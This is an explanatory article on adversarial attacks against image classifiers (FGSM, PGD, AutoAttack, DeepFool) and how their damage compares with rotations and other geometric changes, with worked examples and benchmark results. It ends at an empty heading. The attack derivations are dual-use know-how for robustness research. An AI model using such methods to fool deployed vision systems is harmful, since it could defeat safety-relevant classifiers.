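# Adversarial perturbations and geometric transformations: which degrades image classifiers more?

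## What counts as damage to an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "the digit 7". Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on large sets of labelled pictures. A trained network can label new pictures of the same kind with high accuracy and still fail when someone alters those pictures in ways that would not confuse a person.

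Researchers provoke such failures in two ways. An adversarial perturbation is a change to pixel values computed to make a particular classifier err, and it is usually too small to alter what a person sees. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes one in a single step, while DeepFool searches for the smallest one that causes an error. A geometric transformation moves the content of the picture to new positions by rotating, shifting, scaling, shearing or warping it, without anyone choosing the new pixel values individually. A warp that bends or stretches the picture, as a poor lens does, is called a distortion.

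Whether adversarial perturbations or geometric transformations degrade a classifier more depends on the size of the change, how it is chosen, and how damage is measured. A rotation, for example, can be 2 degrees or 180, and an attacker may choose the angle or it may be random. Damage can mean wrong labels or lower confidence in correct ones.

### From pixels to a prediction

A computer stores an image as an array of whole numbers between 0 and 255. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a set of Stanford lecture slides (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a colour photograph of 800 by 600 pixels. Each pixel needs three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the photograph takes 1.44 million numbers. A classifier maps that array to a list of scores, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score.

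The simplest such function multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and then adds a constant. Li and colleagues give the example of a four-pixel image with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. For the class "dog", the weights are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0 and the constant is 3.2, so the score is 1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9. For "cat", the weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, so the score is −96.8. The score for "ship" is about 61. "Dog" has the highest score, so it is the prediction. A neural network stacks many layers like this with simple nonlinear steps in between, but it is still a function from pixels to scores.

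Scores can be any size, which makes them hard to interpret. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. In another example from the same slides, a classifier gives a picture these three scores:

| Class | Score | *e* to the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3.2 | 24.5 | 0.13 |
| car | 5.1 | 164.0 | 0.87 |
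| frog | −1.7 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

If the picture shows a cat, the classifier is wrong, and the loss measures how badly. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to the correct class, here −ln(0.13) = 2.04. The loss would be zero if the classifier gave "cat" a probability of 1, and ln(10), about 2.3, if it spread its probability evenly over ten classes. An attacker changes the pixels to raise the loss, without changing the weights that training adjusted to lower it.

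To do that efficiently, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which is a list giving the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. Suppose the correct label for the four-pixel image is "cat". Softmax gives "dog" practically all the probability, so the loss is almost exactly the dog score minus the cat score, 437.9 − (−96.8) = 534.7. Raising the third pixel by 1 adds 2.1 to the dog score and 0.1 to the cat score, so the loss rises by 2.0. Raising the fourth pixel by 1 adds nothing to the dog score and 2.0 to the cat score, so the loss falls by 2.0. The whole gradient is (1.3, 1.8, 2.0, −2.0). In a neural network, the chain rule of calculus gives the same kind of list by working back from the loss through the layers to the pixels. Those rates hold only close to the original image, because the network's function is nonlinear.

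Three collections of labelled images recur in the experiments. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains colour images in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and researchers mostly use a version with a thousand classes.

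### The size of a change

An attacker who could change pixels without limit could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a truck, and "truck" would then be the correct answer. Experimenters therefore set a budget, written ε, which is the largest change an attack may make. They usually measure changes to pixel values with a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, in absolute terms, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker adds 3 to the first pixel of the toy image, subtracts 4 from the second and leaves the others unchanged, the change has an L∞ norm of 4 and an L2 norm of √(9 + 16) = 5.

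The L∞ and L2 norms can give opposite rankings of two changes to a real image. Adding 8 to each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture has an L∞ norm of 8 and an L2 norm of about 443. Adding 100 to just one of those numbers has a norm of 100 on both measures. Papers often rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so they write a budget of 8 as 8/255. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) tested CIFAR-10 models trained to withstand L∞ changes of up to 8/255, and ImageNet models trained with a budget of 16/255.

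Norms are an imperfect proxy for what people can see. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, concedes that perceptibility is subjective and that researchers use the norm to approximate it. The proxy fails for geometric changes. Li and colleagues show a photograph beside three altered copies: one partly covered, one tinted, and one shifted by a single pixel. All three are the same pixel distance from the original, so by this measure a shift that a viewer would hardly notice is as large as covering part of the scene.

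Experimenters set the budget for a geometric transformation in degrees of rotation, pixels of shift, or percentage of scaling. There is no standard way to convert between an adversarial perturbation of 8/255 and a rotation of 30 degrees. A finding that one kind of change does more damage therefore applies only to the pair of budgets tested, and a different pair could reverse it.

### What the attacker knows

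NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. The attacker can therefore compute the input gradient directly. NIST calls this assumption very strong but defends it as a way to test a system against the worst possible adversary.

In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to submit images and read the outputs. NIST distinguishes score-based attacks, where the outputs include confidence scores, from decision-based attacks, where the attacker sees only the final label. Neither restriction protects a classifier much, because recent methods can fool one with fairly few queries, typically fewer than 1,000 according to NIST. An attacker can also train a substitute model, use full access to it to compute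 a perturbation, and try the result on the real target.

Sources define "gray-box" and "black-box" attacks differently. NIST uses "gray-box" when the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture but not its parameters. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) classes every attack that queries the model as gray-box and reserves "black-box" for attacks that rely on a substitute model. Under NIST's more common usage, an attacker who sees only the model's outputs is a black-box attacker.

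FGSM and DeepFool are white-box methods, which require knowledge of the model's internals. Rotation requires much less knowledge, since anyone can rotate an image and search for the most harmful angle by trying many and checking the classifier's labels. Comparing the two kinds of change therefore often means comparing attackers with unequal knowledge as well. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against a black-box one, but not the reverse.

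### Fixing the budget, or finding the smallest change

One way to measure damage is to fix ε, attack every test image within that budget, and count how many the classifier still labels correctly. In symbols, with C for the classifier, A for the attack and y for the correct label of each of N images x, the accuracy under attack is

Acc = (1/N) × (number of images for which C(A(x)) = y).

The accuracy drop is the accuracy on unchanged images minus the accuracy on altered ones, in percentage points. The undefended CIFAR-10 network in Dong and colleagues' benchmark labelled 92.6% of unchanged images correctly, so an attack that cut its accuracy to 10% would cause a drop of 82.6 points. Papers often report an attack success rate instead. For untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, Dong and colleagues calculate this rate using only the images that the classifier originally labelled correctly.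 In the example above, the rate would be 82.6/92.6, or 89%, provided that the attack corrected none of the original mistakes. The two measures give different figures for the same result, so they should not share a column in a table.

The alternative to a fixed budget is to find the smallest change to each image that flips its predicted label. The usual summary is the mean or median length of that change over the test set. Modas describes this length as the distance from the image to the classifier's decision boundary, the surface in the space of all possible images where the predicted label changes. FGSM uses a fixed budget, while DeepFool looks for the smallest change.

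The individual distances determine the classifier's accuracy at any budget. Suppose five images, all correctly labelled at first, have smallest label-flipping changes with L2 norms of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 3.0. Accuracy is 100% with a budget of 0.1, 40% with a budget of 0.6 and 20% with a budget of 1.0. The mean distance is also 1.0, even though four of the five images fail before reaching it. Dong and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the whole range of budgets because, in their experiments, which of two defences looked stronger could depend on the budget.

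Both measures depend on the quality of the attack. Carlini and colleagues define the ideal quantities as the averages, over images, of the highest loss reachable within the budget and of the smallest distance to an error. They add that exact computation is usually intractable. Real attacks only approximate these quantities, and a poor attack makes the classifier look more robust than it is, because it leaves the accuracy too high or reports too long a distance. Little measured damage may therefore reflect either a robust classifier or a poor attack.

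### Average case and worst case

A classifier's accuracy can be measured in the average case, under a random change, or in the worst case, under the most damaging change allowed, which requires a separate search for each image. Carlini and colleagues note that the average case can often be estimated simply by taking the mean of a few hundred or a few thousand random samples, but that no such shortcut exists for the worst case. They imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure, yet an adversary might find one directly.

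A classifier can tolerate a good deal of random noise in an image's pixel values and still be fooled by a much smaller change computed to cause an error. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) derived bounds on how much random noise a classifier tolerates and found that this exceeds its tolerance for worst-case perturbations by a factor typically on the order of the square root of the number of input values. That square root is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 1,200 for the 800 by 600 photograph.

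Rotations can also be chosen at random or by search, and the gap in accuracy can be just as large. For example, a classifier might mislabel each picture at one in twenty of the permitted angles, with different bad angles for different pictures. Its accuracy would be 95% under random rotation but zero against someone who searches for a bad angle for each picture, even though the classifier and the range of angles are the same. An adversarial perturbation is found by search, so comparing its accuracy drop with the drop from random rotation compares search with chance at least as much as it compares pixel changes with geometry.

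### Accuracy and confidence

Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability. Softmax gives a probability for every class, and "confidence" can mean the probability of either the predicted class or the true class. The two differ when an attack succeeds. In the table above, the classifier labels a picture of a cat "car", with a confidence of 0.87 in the predicted class and 0.13 in the true class. *Neural Clamping* (2022) uses "confidence" alone for the probability of the top class and "class-wise" confidence for the rest, but not everyone follows this convention.

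Damage to an image classifier can mean lower accuracy, lower confidence in the predicted class, or lower confidence in the true class, and a drop in one is not a reliable measure of a drop in another. If an attack changes the output for a picture of a cat from 0.95 for "cat" to 0.95 for "car", confidence in the predicted class is unchanged, while confidence in the true class collapses. A rotation that lowers "cat" from 0.95 to 0.55 reduces confidence by 40 points but doesn't affect accuracy, because "cat" is still the top prediction. When the top two classes score 0.51 and 0.49, a tiny change can make a correct label wrong while barely changing confidence.

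A classifier's confidence can differ from its chance of being right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that the networks of its day were more accurate than those of a decade earlier, but that their probabilities no longer matched how often they were correct. That finding is now old, but the distinction still holds. A confidence of 0.87 is an output of the softmax formula and doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier has an 87% chance of being right.

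### When the correct label changes too

All of these measures assume that the original label is still correct after the change. Carlini and colleagues state this as an assumption behind small budgets, and in NIST's account of adversarial examples, people still recognise the original class. Even simple geometric transformations can violate the assumption. *Bucketed PCA Neural Networks with Neurons Mirroring Signals* (2021) gives the example of a 6 that becomes a 9 when rotated 180 degrees. A classifier that then outputs "9" is correct, but a test that keeps the label "6" will count this as an error.

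Rotating or shifting a training image can also change its correct label. *No Routing Needed Between Capsules* (2020) describes an upside-down 2 as closer to a malformed 5, and its training scheme for MNIST limited rotations to 30 degrees either way and shifts to 2 pixels. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) dropped rotation entirely for SVHN, a set of house-number digits, and also dropped horizontal shifts because an 8 pushed halfway out of the frame can look like a 3. It kept both for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which is reasonable because turning a picture of a frog on its side doesn't change its label.

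The permissible range therefore depends on the pictures, and experimenters do not always stay within it. *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Rotational Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) rotated MNIST and CIFAR-10 images by random angles between 0 and 360 degrees. Some of the errors on MNIST may well involve digits that no longer have a single right answer. The CIFAR-10 labels remain correct, but the rotation slightly crops some of the pictures, so missing content may account for part of any loss in accuracy. MNIST digits sit inside a black border, so the cropping is negligible for them.

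## How does the fast gradient sign method change an image?

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel value in an image by the same amount, ε. It adds ε where a higher value would raise the classifier's loss, and subtracts ε where a lower value would. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the method and contains its best-known illustration, a photograph of a panda that a network mislabelled after the change. The method is fast because it needs only one gradient calculation, but it often misses more harmful changes of the same size.

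### Deriving the perturbation

Write x for the image, y for its correct label, θ for the network's weights and J(θ, x, y) for the loss. The attacker wants a perturbation η that makes J(θ, x + η, y) as large as possible, while no entry of η exceeds ε in absolute value. The loss of a neural network is too complicated to maximise exactly, so FGSM uses a straight-line approximation around the original image:

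J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

Here g is the gradient ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y) and n is the number of pixel values. The first term on the right is fixed. Each of the other terms involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can maximise them separately. The product gᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full permitted size, ε. Doing this for every pixel value gives the formula for FGSM:

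η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The sign function returns +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. According to the approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

The method uses the sign of the gradient because the L∞ norm limits only the largest change to any pixel value, so every value can change by ε. Even a pixel with a tiny gradient changes by the full amount. If the L2 norm were limited instead, the best perturbation under the same approximation would be proportional to the gradient, and pixels with steep gradients would change most.

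### From forward pass to altered image

An attacker with full access to the network carries out the method in five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the correct label. This is the forward pass.
2. Work back from the loss to the pixels to obtain the gradient, leaving the weights unchanged. This is the backward pass.
3. Replace each entry of the gradient with its sign.
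4. Multiply the signs by ε and add the result to the image.
5. Clip the image, which means moving any value below 0 up to 0 and any value above 255 down to 255.

The four-pixel image from the previous section had the values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and the gradient of its loss for the label "cat" was (1.3, 1.8, 2.0, −2.0). With ε = 8, the attacker adds 8 to the first three values and subtracts 8 from the fourth, which gives 64, 239, 32 and −6. Pixel values can't be negative, so the −6 is clipped to 0. The loss rises by 8 × 1.3 + 8 × 1.8 + 8 × 2.0 + 2 × 2.0 = 44.8, from 534.7 to 579.5. The toy classifier had already mislabelled this image as a dog, so the attack only makes the error worse, but the steps are the same for an image it labels correctly.

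Implementations differ in small ways that can affect results. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) documents a widely used library of attacks. The library makes clipping optional, and the report's formula for FGSM leaves out the sign function, which would give a different perturbation. Papernot and colleagues ask experimenters to state the library version and all attack settings so that results can be compared.

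The attacker can also aim for a particular wrong label by computing the loss for that label and subtracting the signed gradient, which lowers the loss. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, often targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability.

### Exact for logistic regression, approximate for deep networks

Logistic regression is a classifier for two classes, labelled +1 and −1. It computes a score, w·x + b, where x is the image, w is the list of weights and b is a constant, and it predicts the class that matches the score's sign. If y is the correct label, the loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). The loss depends on the image only through y(w·x + b), the score's margin in favour of the correct class, and it increases as the margin shrinks.

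To do the most damage within the budget, the attacker must reduce the margin as far as possible. Each pixel value contributes separately to the margin, so the best attack moves each one by ε against the correct class, as FGSM does. The loss is curved, but it always rises as the margin falls, so FGSM's straight-line approximation still finds the maximum loss within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on unchanged MNIST digits and 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. That is a large budget, but MNIST images are almost purely black and white, and people can still read the altered digits.

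With more than two classes, the method can fail to find the maximum loss even if every score is a linear function of the pixels. The change that most favours "dog" over "cat" may differ from the one that most favours "ship" over "cat", and the gradient mixes the two according to the current probabilities of "dog" and "ship". Deep networks add another source of error because many use piecewise linear units, such as those that output zero for negative inputs and follow a straight line for positive ones. As the pixels change, units switch from one piece to another and the gradient changes, so a gradient computed at the original image may be inaccurate at the edge of the budget.

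### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial perturbations work because deep networks behave too much like linear functions of a very large number of inputs. A common guess at the time was that they worked because deep networks were extremely nonlinear.

The argument behind the method starts with a single linear score, w·x. If an attacker moves each of an image's n pixel values by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score changes by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|), or ε·m·n, where m is the mean absolute weight. The L∞ norm of the perturbation is ε regardless of the image's size, but for a given m its effect on the score grows with n, so changes that are individually too small to matter can add up to a large change in the score.

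Take a CIFAR-10 image, with n = 3,072 values on a scale from 0 to 1, weights with a mean absolute size of 0.01, and a budget of 8/255. The score moves by

(8/255) × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96.

If no other score moved, this would multiply the odds of that class against any other by e^0.96, or about 2.6.

Now suppose someone adds or subtracts 8/255 at random for each value. If all the weights have the same magnitude, each change moves the score up or down by 0.00031 with equal chance, and most of these movements cancel. The typical total is ε·m·√n, or about 0.017, which changes the odds by less than 2%. The two perturbations have the same L∞ and L2 norms, but the chosen signs change the score about 55 times as much as random signs typically do. This factor is the square root of 3,072, which also appears in the previous section's comparison of random noise with worst-case perturbations.

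The claim that the effect grows with n assumes that the weights don't shrink as images get larger. If a classifier for images with four times as many pixel values had weights a quarter of the size, ε·m·n would be unchanged. The advantage of chosen signs over random ones would still double, because the ratio √n doesn't depend on m.

Several of Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments support the explanation. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM caused an error rate of 99.9% in a simple linear classifier with a softmax output, 89.4% in a maxout network (a deep network built from piecewise linear units), and 55.4% in a radial basis function (RBF) network, a strongly nonlinear model that recognises a class only near a stored point. Training maxout networks with random noise of the same size made little difference, with error rates under FGSM of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. That fits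 the arithmetic above, in which random changes mostly cancel. The researchers also traced a maxout network's scores for one digit as ε varied. The scores followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong predictions were stable over a wide range of ε.

The explanation also accounts for some errors that different models share. Goodfellow and colleagues computed perturbations on a maxout network and tested other classifiers on the altered images. When the linear softmax classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the RBF network and the maxout network. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis doesn't explain all of the maxout network's errors or all the errors that models share.

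Later work supports the linear view for small perturbations and weakens it for larger ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that for small ε the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same images as a much more thorough search. They also found harmful perturbations that had a negative inner product with the gradient. Such a perturbation would lower the loss if the loss were linear, and raises it only because the loss surface curves. As the perturbations grew, they aligned less closely with the original gradient.

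Mądry and colleagues also trained deep networks that resist FGSM far better than ordinary ones, although they are built from the same kinds of units. Piecewise linear units therefore don't make a network vulnerable by themselves, and what the network learns also matters. The linear explanation accounts well for why one easily computed step does so much damage, but it doesn't fully explain where a network's errors lie.

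### How accuracy falls as ε grows

In tests on pretrained ImageNet networks, accuracy falls steeply at first as ε increases, then plateaus over a long range. Under a linear model, we would expect every increase in ε to do more damage.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, attacked Google's Inception v3 image classifier on all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, varying ε from 2 to 128 on the 0 to 255 scale. Even the smallest values of ε cut accuracy roughly in half. Accuracy then stayed at about the same level up to ε = 32 and declined slowly to almost zero at 128. At the highest values, people cannot recognise the images either, so those errors are not evidence of a flaw in the classifier. The researchers limited their other experiments to ε of 16 or less, where a viewer sees slight noise at most.

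In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, the same team's Inception v3 scored 78.4% on unchanged images. FGSM with budgets between 2 and 32 lowered its accuracy to about 31–37%, a drop of 41 to 47 points.

Two later papers found a much lower plateau in other networks. Sen and Dasgupta (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Classification Models*, ran FGSM on three pretrained networks with ten budgets from 0.01 to 0.10. Sen, Sen and Chatterjee (2023) ran the same test on three more networks in a paper with the same main title. The table shows accuracy, converted from the error rates in both papers.

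| Network | Unchanged images | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 80.9% | 16.6% | 6.4% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 74.7% | 17.2% | 8.9% | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| DenseNet-161 | 84.9% | 20.9% | 9.9% | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 86.7% | 22.8% | 12.9% | 8.0% | 8.9% |
| AlexNet | 71.9% | 21.0% | 7.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| RegNetY 400MF | 81.3% | 10.4% | 4.9% | 3.0% | 3.8% |

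The budgets (ε) in the table are smaller than they look. Both papers equate ε = 0.02 with a change of about 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, but if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, 0.02 would be a change of about 5. ε therefore probably refers to the rescaled values that these networks take as input. If so, ε = 0.10 is a change of roughly 5/255, and a change of about 1/255 is enough to push accuracy below 13% in all six networks.

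An easy sample may have raised the accuracy on unchanged images. Every error rate in these tests is a multiple of 0.02 points, which suggests a sample of 5,000 images. GoogLeNet's error on unchanged images is 25.3% here, while Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, measured 31.3% for a pretrained GoogLeNet on ImageNet's validation set. An easier sample would make the drops in accuracy look somewhat larger, but it could hardly account for a fall of 60 or 70 points.

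The correct class often remains among the network's top five predictions after the attack. At ε = 0.01, ResNet-34 ranked the correct class first for only 16.6% of images but in the top five for 56.2%. ImageNet has many similar classes, including several breeds of sled dog, and a small perturbation can be enough to change the top prediction from one to another.

Accuracy falls more gradually on MNIST. Sen and colleagues trained a small network that scored 97.0% on unchanged digits, 85.6% at ε = 0.1, 54.1% at 0.2 and 27.3% at 0.3. Mądry and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network fell from 99.2% to 6.4% at ε = 0.3. The two networks' accuracy therefore differed by about 21 points under the same attack at ε = 0.3. All of these measurements are historical, and the ImageNet networks date from 2012 to 2020.

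### Where one step fails

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and then moves as far as the budget allows. If the loss surface curves, this can overshoot. Suppose that moving a distance t in the FGSM direction raises the loss by t − t²/10. The slope at the start is positive, so FGSM takes the full step. With a budget of 8, the loss rises by 1.6, while a step of 5 would have raised it by 2.5. A different direction, which can't be found from the original gradient, might have raised it even more.

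The table above shows signs of this. ResNet-101 labelled 7.8% of images correctly at ε = 0.06, its lowest accuracy, and 8.9% at ε = 0.10. Every perturbation available at the smaller budget was also available at the larger one, so a perfect attack would have done at least as well at ε = 0.10. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the same limit when they compared FGSM with their own method, DeepFool. On some datasets, FGSM couldn't make the classifier mislabel every image even with a very large ε, so they used the smallest ε that caused errors on 90% of the images.

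The failure is more serious when someone uses FGSM to test a defence. Kurakin and colleagues trained networks on images altered by one-step attacks, a form of adversarial training. Networks trained on FGSM images then classified new FGSM images more accurately than unchanged ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and the result is simple and predictable enough for a network to learn to recover the label from it. They called this label leaking and advised against evaluating robustness with FGSM or any other attack that relies on the true label in this way. They suggested using the network's own top prediction instead.

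Replacing the label removes the leak, but a one-step test can still make a defence look much stronger than it is. Kurakin and colleagues trained another Inception v3 with a one-step attack aimed at the least likely class. At ε = 8, its accuracy was 74.5% against the same one-step attack but only 3.0% against a version that took several smaller steps.

Even if a rotation reduces accuracy more than FGSM does, a better search for perturbations within the same pixel budget might reduce it more than the rotation.

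### Projected gradient descent

One remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio did this in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* and called it the "basic iterative method". Each step changed every pixel value by 1, then clipped the result to within ε of the original value. At ε = 8, they took ten steps.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, adds a random start. The attacker begins by adding a random amount between −ε and ε to every pixel value. At each step after that, with α for the step size, the attacker computes

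xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y))).

Clip is the projection in projected gradient descent. It moves each pixel value to the nearest value that is within ε of the original and within the valid range. The attacker repeats the step a fixed number of times and may start again from other random points, keeping any image that the classifier mislabels. FGSM is the special case with no random start and a single step of size ε.

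With ε = 8 and α = 2, a random start might move a pixel's value from 100 to 103. If the gradient is positive for the next three steps, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which clipping reduces to 108. The other pixels have also changed by then, so the gradient for this one may have turned negative, in which case the next step lowers it to 106. FGSM would have changed the value from 100 to 108 in its only step.

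Mądry and colleagues tested how much the extra steps matter on a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist PGD. With ε = 8, its accuracy was:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

FGSM caused a drop of 31.2 points, and 20-step PGD caused a drop of 41.5. Random restarts can also make PGD stronger. On their robust MNIST network, with ε = 0.3, 100-step PGD reduced accuracy to 91.8% with one random start and to 89.3% with 20.

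PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst perturbation either. To see how close it comes, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts for each of several images. The runs for each image ended at many different points, in nearly perpendicular directions from the image, but the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would do much better. Their evidence was experimental, and they acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

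More steps don't help an attacker much if the objective is poorly chosen. When Kurakin and colleagues attacked an undefended Inception v3 at ε = 8, the basic iterative method reduced accuracy to 26.4% when it raised the loss for the correct class, and to 1.8% when it pushed the image towards the least likely class.

### AutoAttack

By 2020, PGD was the most popular test of robustness, but many defences that had passed it later turned out to be weak. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes this to how researchers used PGD. They used a fixed step size, and the result depended heavily on its value. The loss also usually stopped rising after a few steps, so taking many steps did not guarantee a strong attack. Many researchers also relied on PGD alone.

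Croce and Hein's version, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size as it runs. The first steps have size 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. At set checkpoints, the program halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss so far has stopped rising. After halving, it resumes from the image with that highest loss. The user chooses only the total number of steps.

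They also replaced the usual loss, because it can make a weak classifier look robust. Suppose the correct label for the four-pixel image is "dog", with a score of 437.9, and the next highest score is about 61. The softmax probability of "dog" then differs from 1 by about e to the power −377, which a computer working at ordinary precision rounds to zero. The gradient and its sign are therefore zero for every pixel, so neither FGSM nor PGD changes the image. Dividing every score by 100 would restore a usable gradient without changing any prediction.

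The new loss, the difference of logits ratio, avoids this by using the scores directly. It takes the correct class's score minus the highest other score, divides by the gap between the first and third highest scores overall, and reverses the sign. For the toy image it is −(437.9 − 61)/(437.9 + 96.8), or about −0.70, and dividing all the scores by 100 doesn't change it. The loss is positive only when the classifier misclassifies the image.

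Changing the loss lowered accuracy more than changing the step size did. Croce and Hein compared attacks on 43 models trained to resist L∞ perturbations. With the usual loss, the models' average accuracy was 54.84% under the best standard setting of PGD and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. With the new loss, average accuracy under Auto-PGD fell to 48.53%.

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

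- Auto-PGD with the usual loss.
- Auto-PGD with a version of the new loss that aims at nine likely wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and uses no gradients.

An image counts as correctly classified only if the classifier withstands all four attacks. The attacks are of different kinds, so if one fails, another may still succeed. On one CIFAR-10 defence, FAB left accuracy at the original 79.3%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.4% and the full set to 18.5%.

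Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. For all but one, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and the exception differed by 0.03 points. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. An ImageNet network trained to resist perturbations had an accuracy of 63.4% on unchanged images and 27.6% under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, compared with a reported 33.4% under attack. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model came closer to its reported accuracy, with 44.0% compared with 47.0%.

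These results explain why PGD and then AutoAttack replaced FGSM as tests of robustness. FGSM remains useful as a quick check, since a classifier that fails under one step will also fail under a better search. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. It is still in use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark and applies it to 1,024 validation images per model.

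## How does DeepFool find the smallest change that flips the label?

DeepFool moves an image towards the nearest decision boundary until the predicted label changes. Unlike FGSM and PGD, it has no preset limit on the size of the change. Accuracy afterwards is close to zero by design, so the useful measure is how far each image had to move.

### Two classes and a straight boundary

The simplest case is a two-class model such as logistic regression, where the sign of a single score, f(x) = w·x + b, decides the label. The boundary is the set of images where f(x) = 0. For an image with two pixels, this is a straight line.

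The shortest path from a point to a line meets the line at a right angle. The weights w, read as a direction, are perpendicular to the boundary, so the smallest L2 perturbation must be some multiple of w. Adding t·w to the image changes the score by t‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the L2 norm of the weights. Setting the new score to zero gives t = −f(x)/‖w‖², and so

r = −f(x)w/‖w‖².

The length of this perturbation is |f(x)|/‖w‖.

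If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and an image has pixel values (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20, and ‖w‖² is 9 + 16 = 25. The perturbation is −(20/25) × (3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), which has length 4. It moves the image to (0.6, 0.8), where the score is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0.

FGSM would lower both pixels by the same amount. Each unit of change lowers the score by 7, so FGSM needs a change of 20/7, or about 2.86, to reach the boundary. Its perturbation has an L2 norm of 4.04, slightly larger than DeepFool's, but a smaller L∞ norm, 2.86 compared with 3.2. Each method gives the smallest change under the norm it uses, which is L2 for DeepFool and L∞ for FGSM.

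The score alone doesn't show how far the image is from the boundary. Doubling the weights and the constant would raise the score to 40 but leave the distance at 4.

### More than two classes

With several classes, a boundary separates the predicted class from each of the others. To find the distance to each boundary, the attacker divides the gap between the two classes' scores by the length of the difference between the scores' gradients. That length measures how fast the gap can close. The attacker then chooses the class with the nearest boundary.

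Suppose a classifier labels a picture "cat". The score for "frog" is 1 lower, and the difference between the gradients of the two scores has length 1, so the boundary with "frog" is 1/1 = 1 away. The score for "truck" is 2 lower than the score for "cat", but the gradient difference has length 4, so that boundary is 2/4 = 0.5 away, closer than the boundary with "frog" even though "frog" has the second-highest score.

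If *d* is the gradient of the chosen class's score minus the gradient of the predicted class's score, the perturbation is

r = (gap/‖d‖²) · d.

When every score is a linear function of the pixels, the gradients are the same everywhere and this formula gives the exact minimum.

### The loop for deep networks

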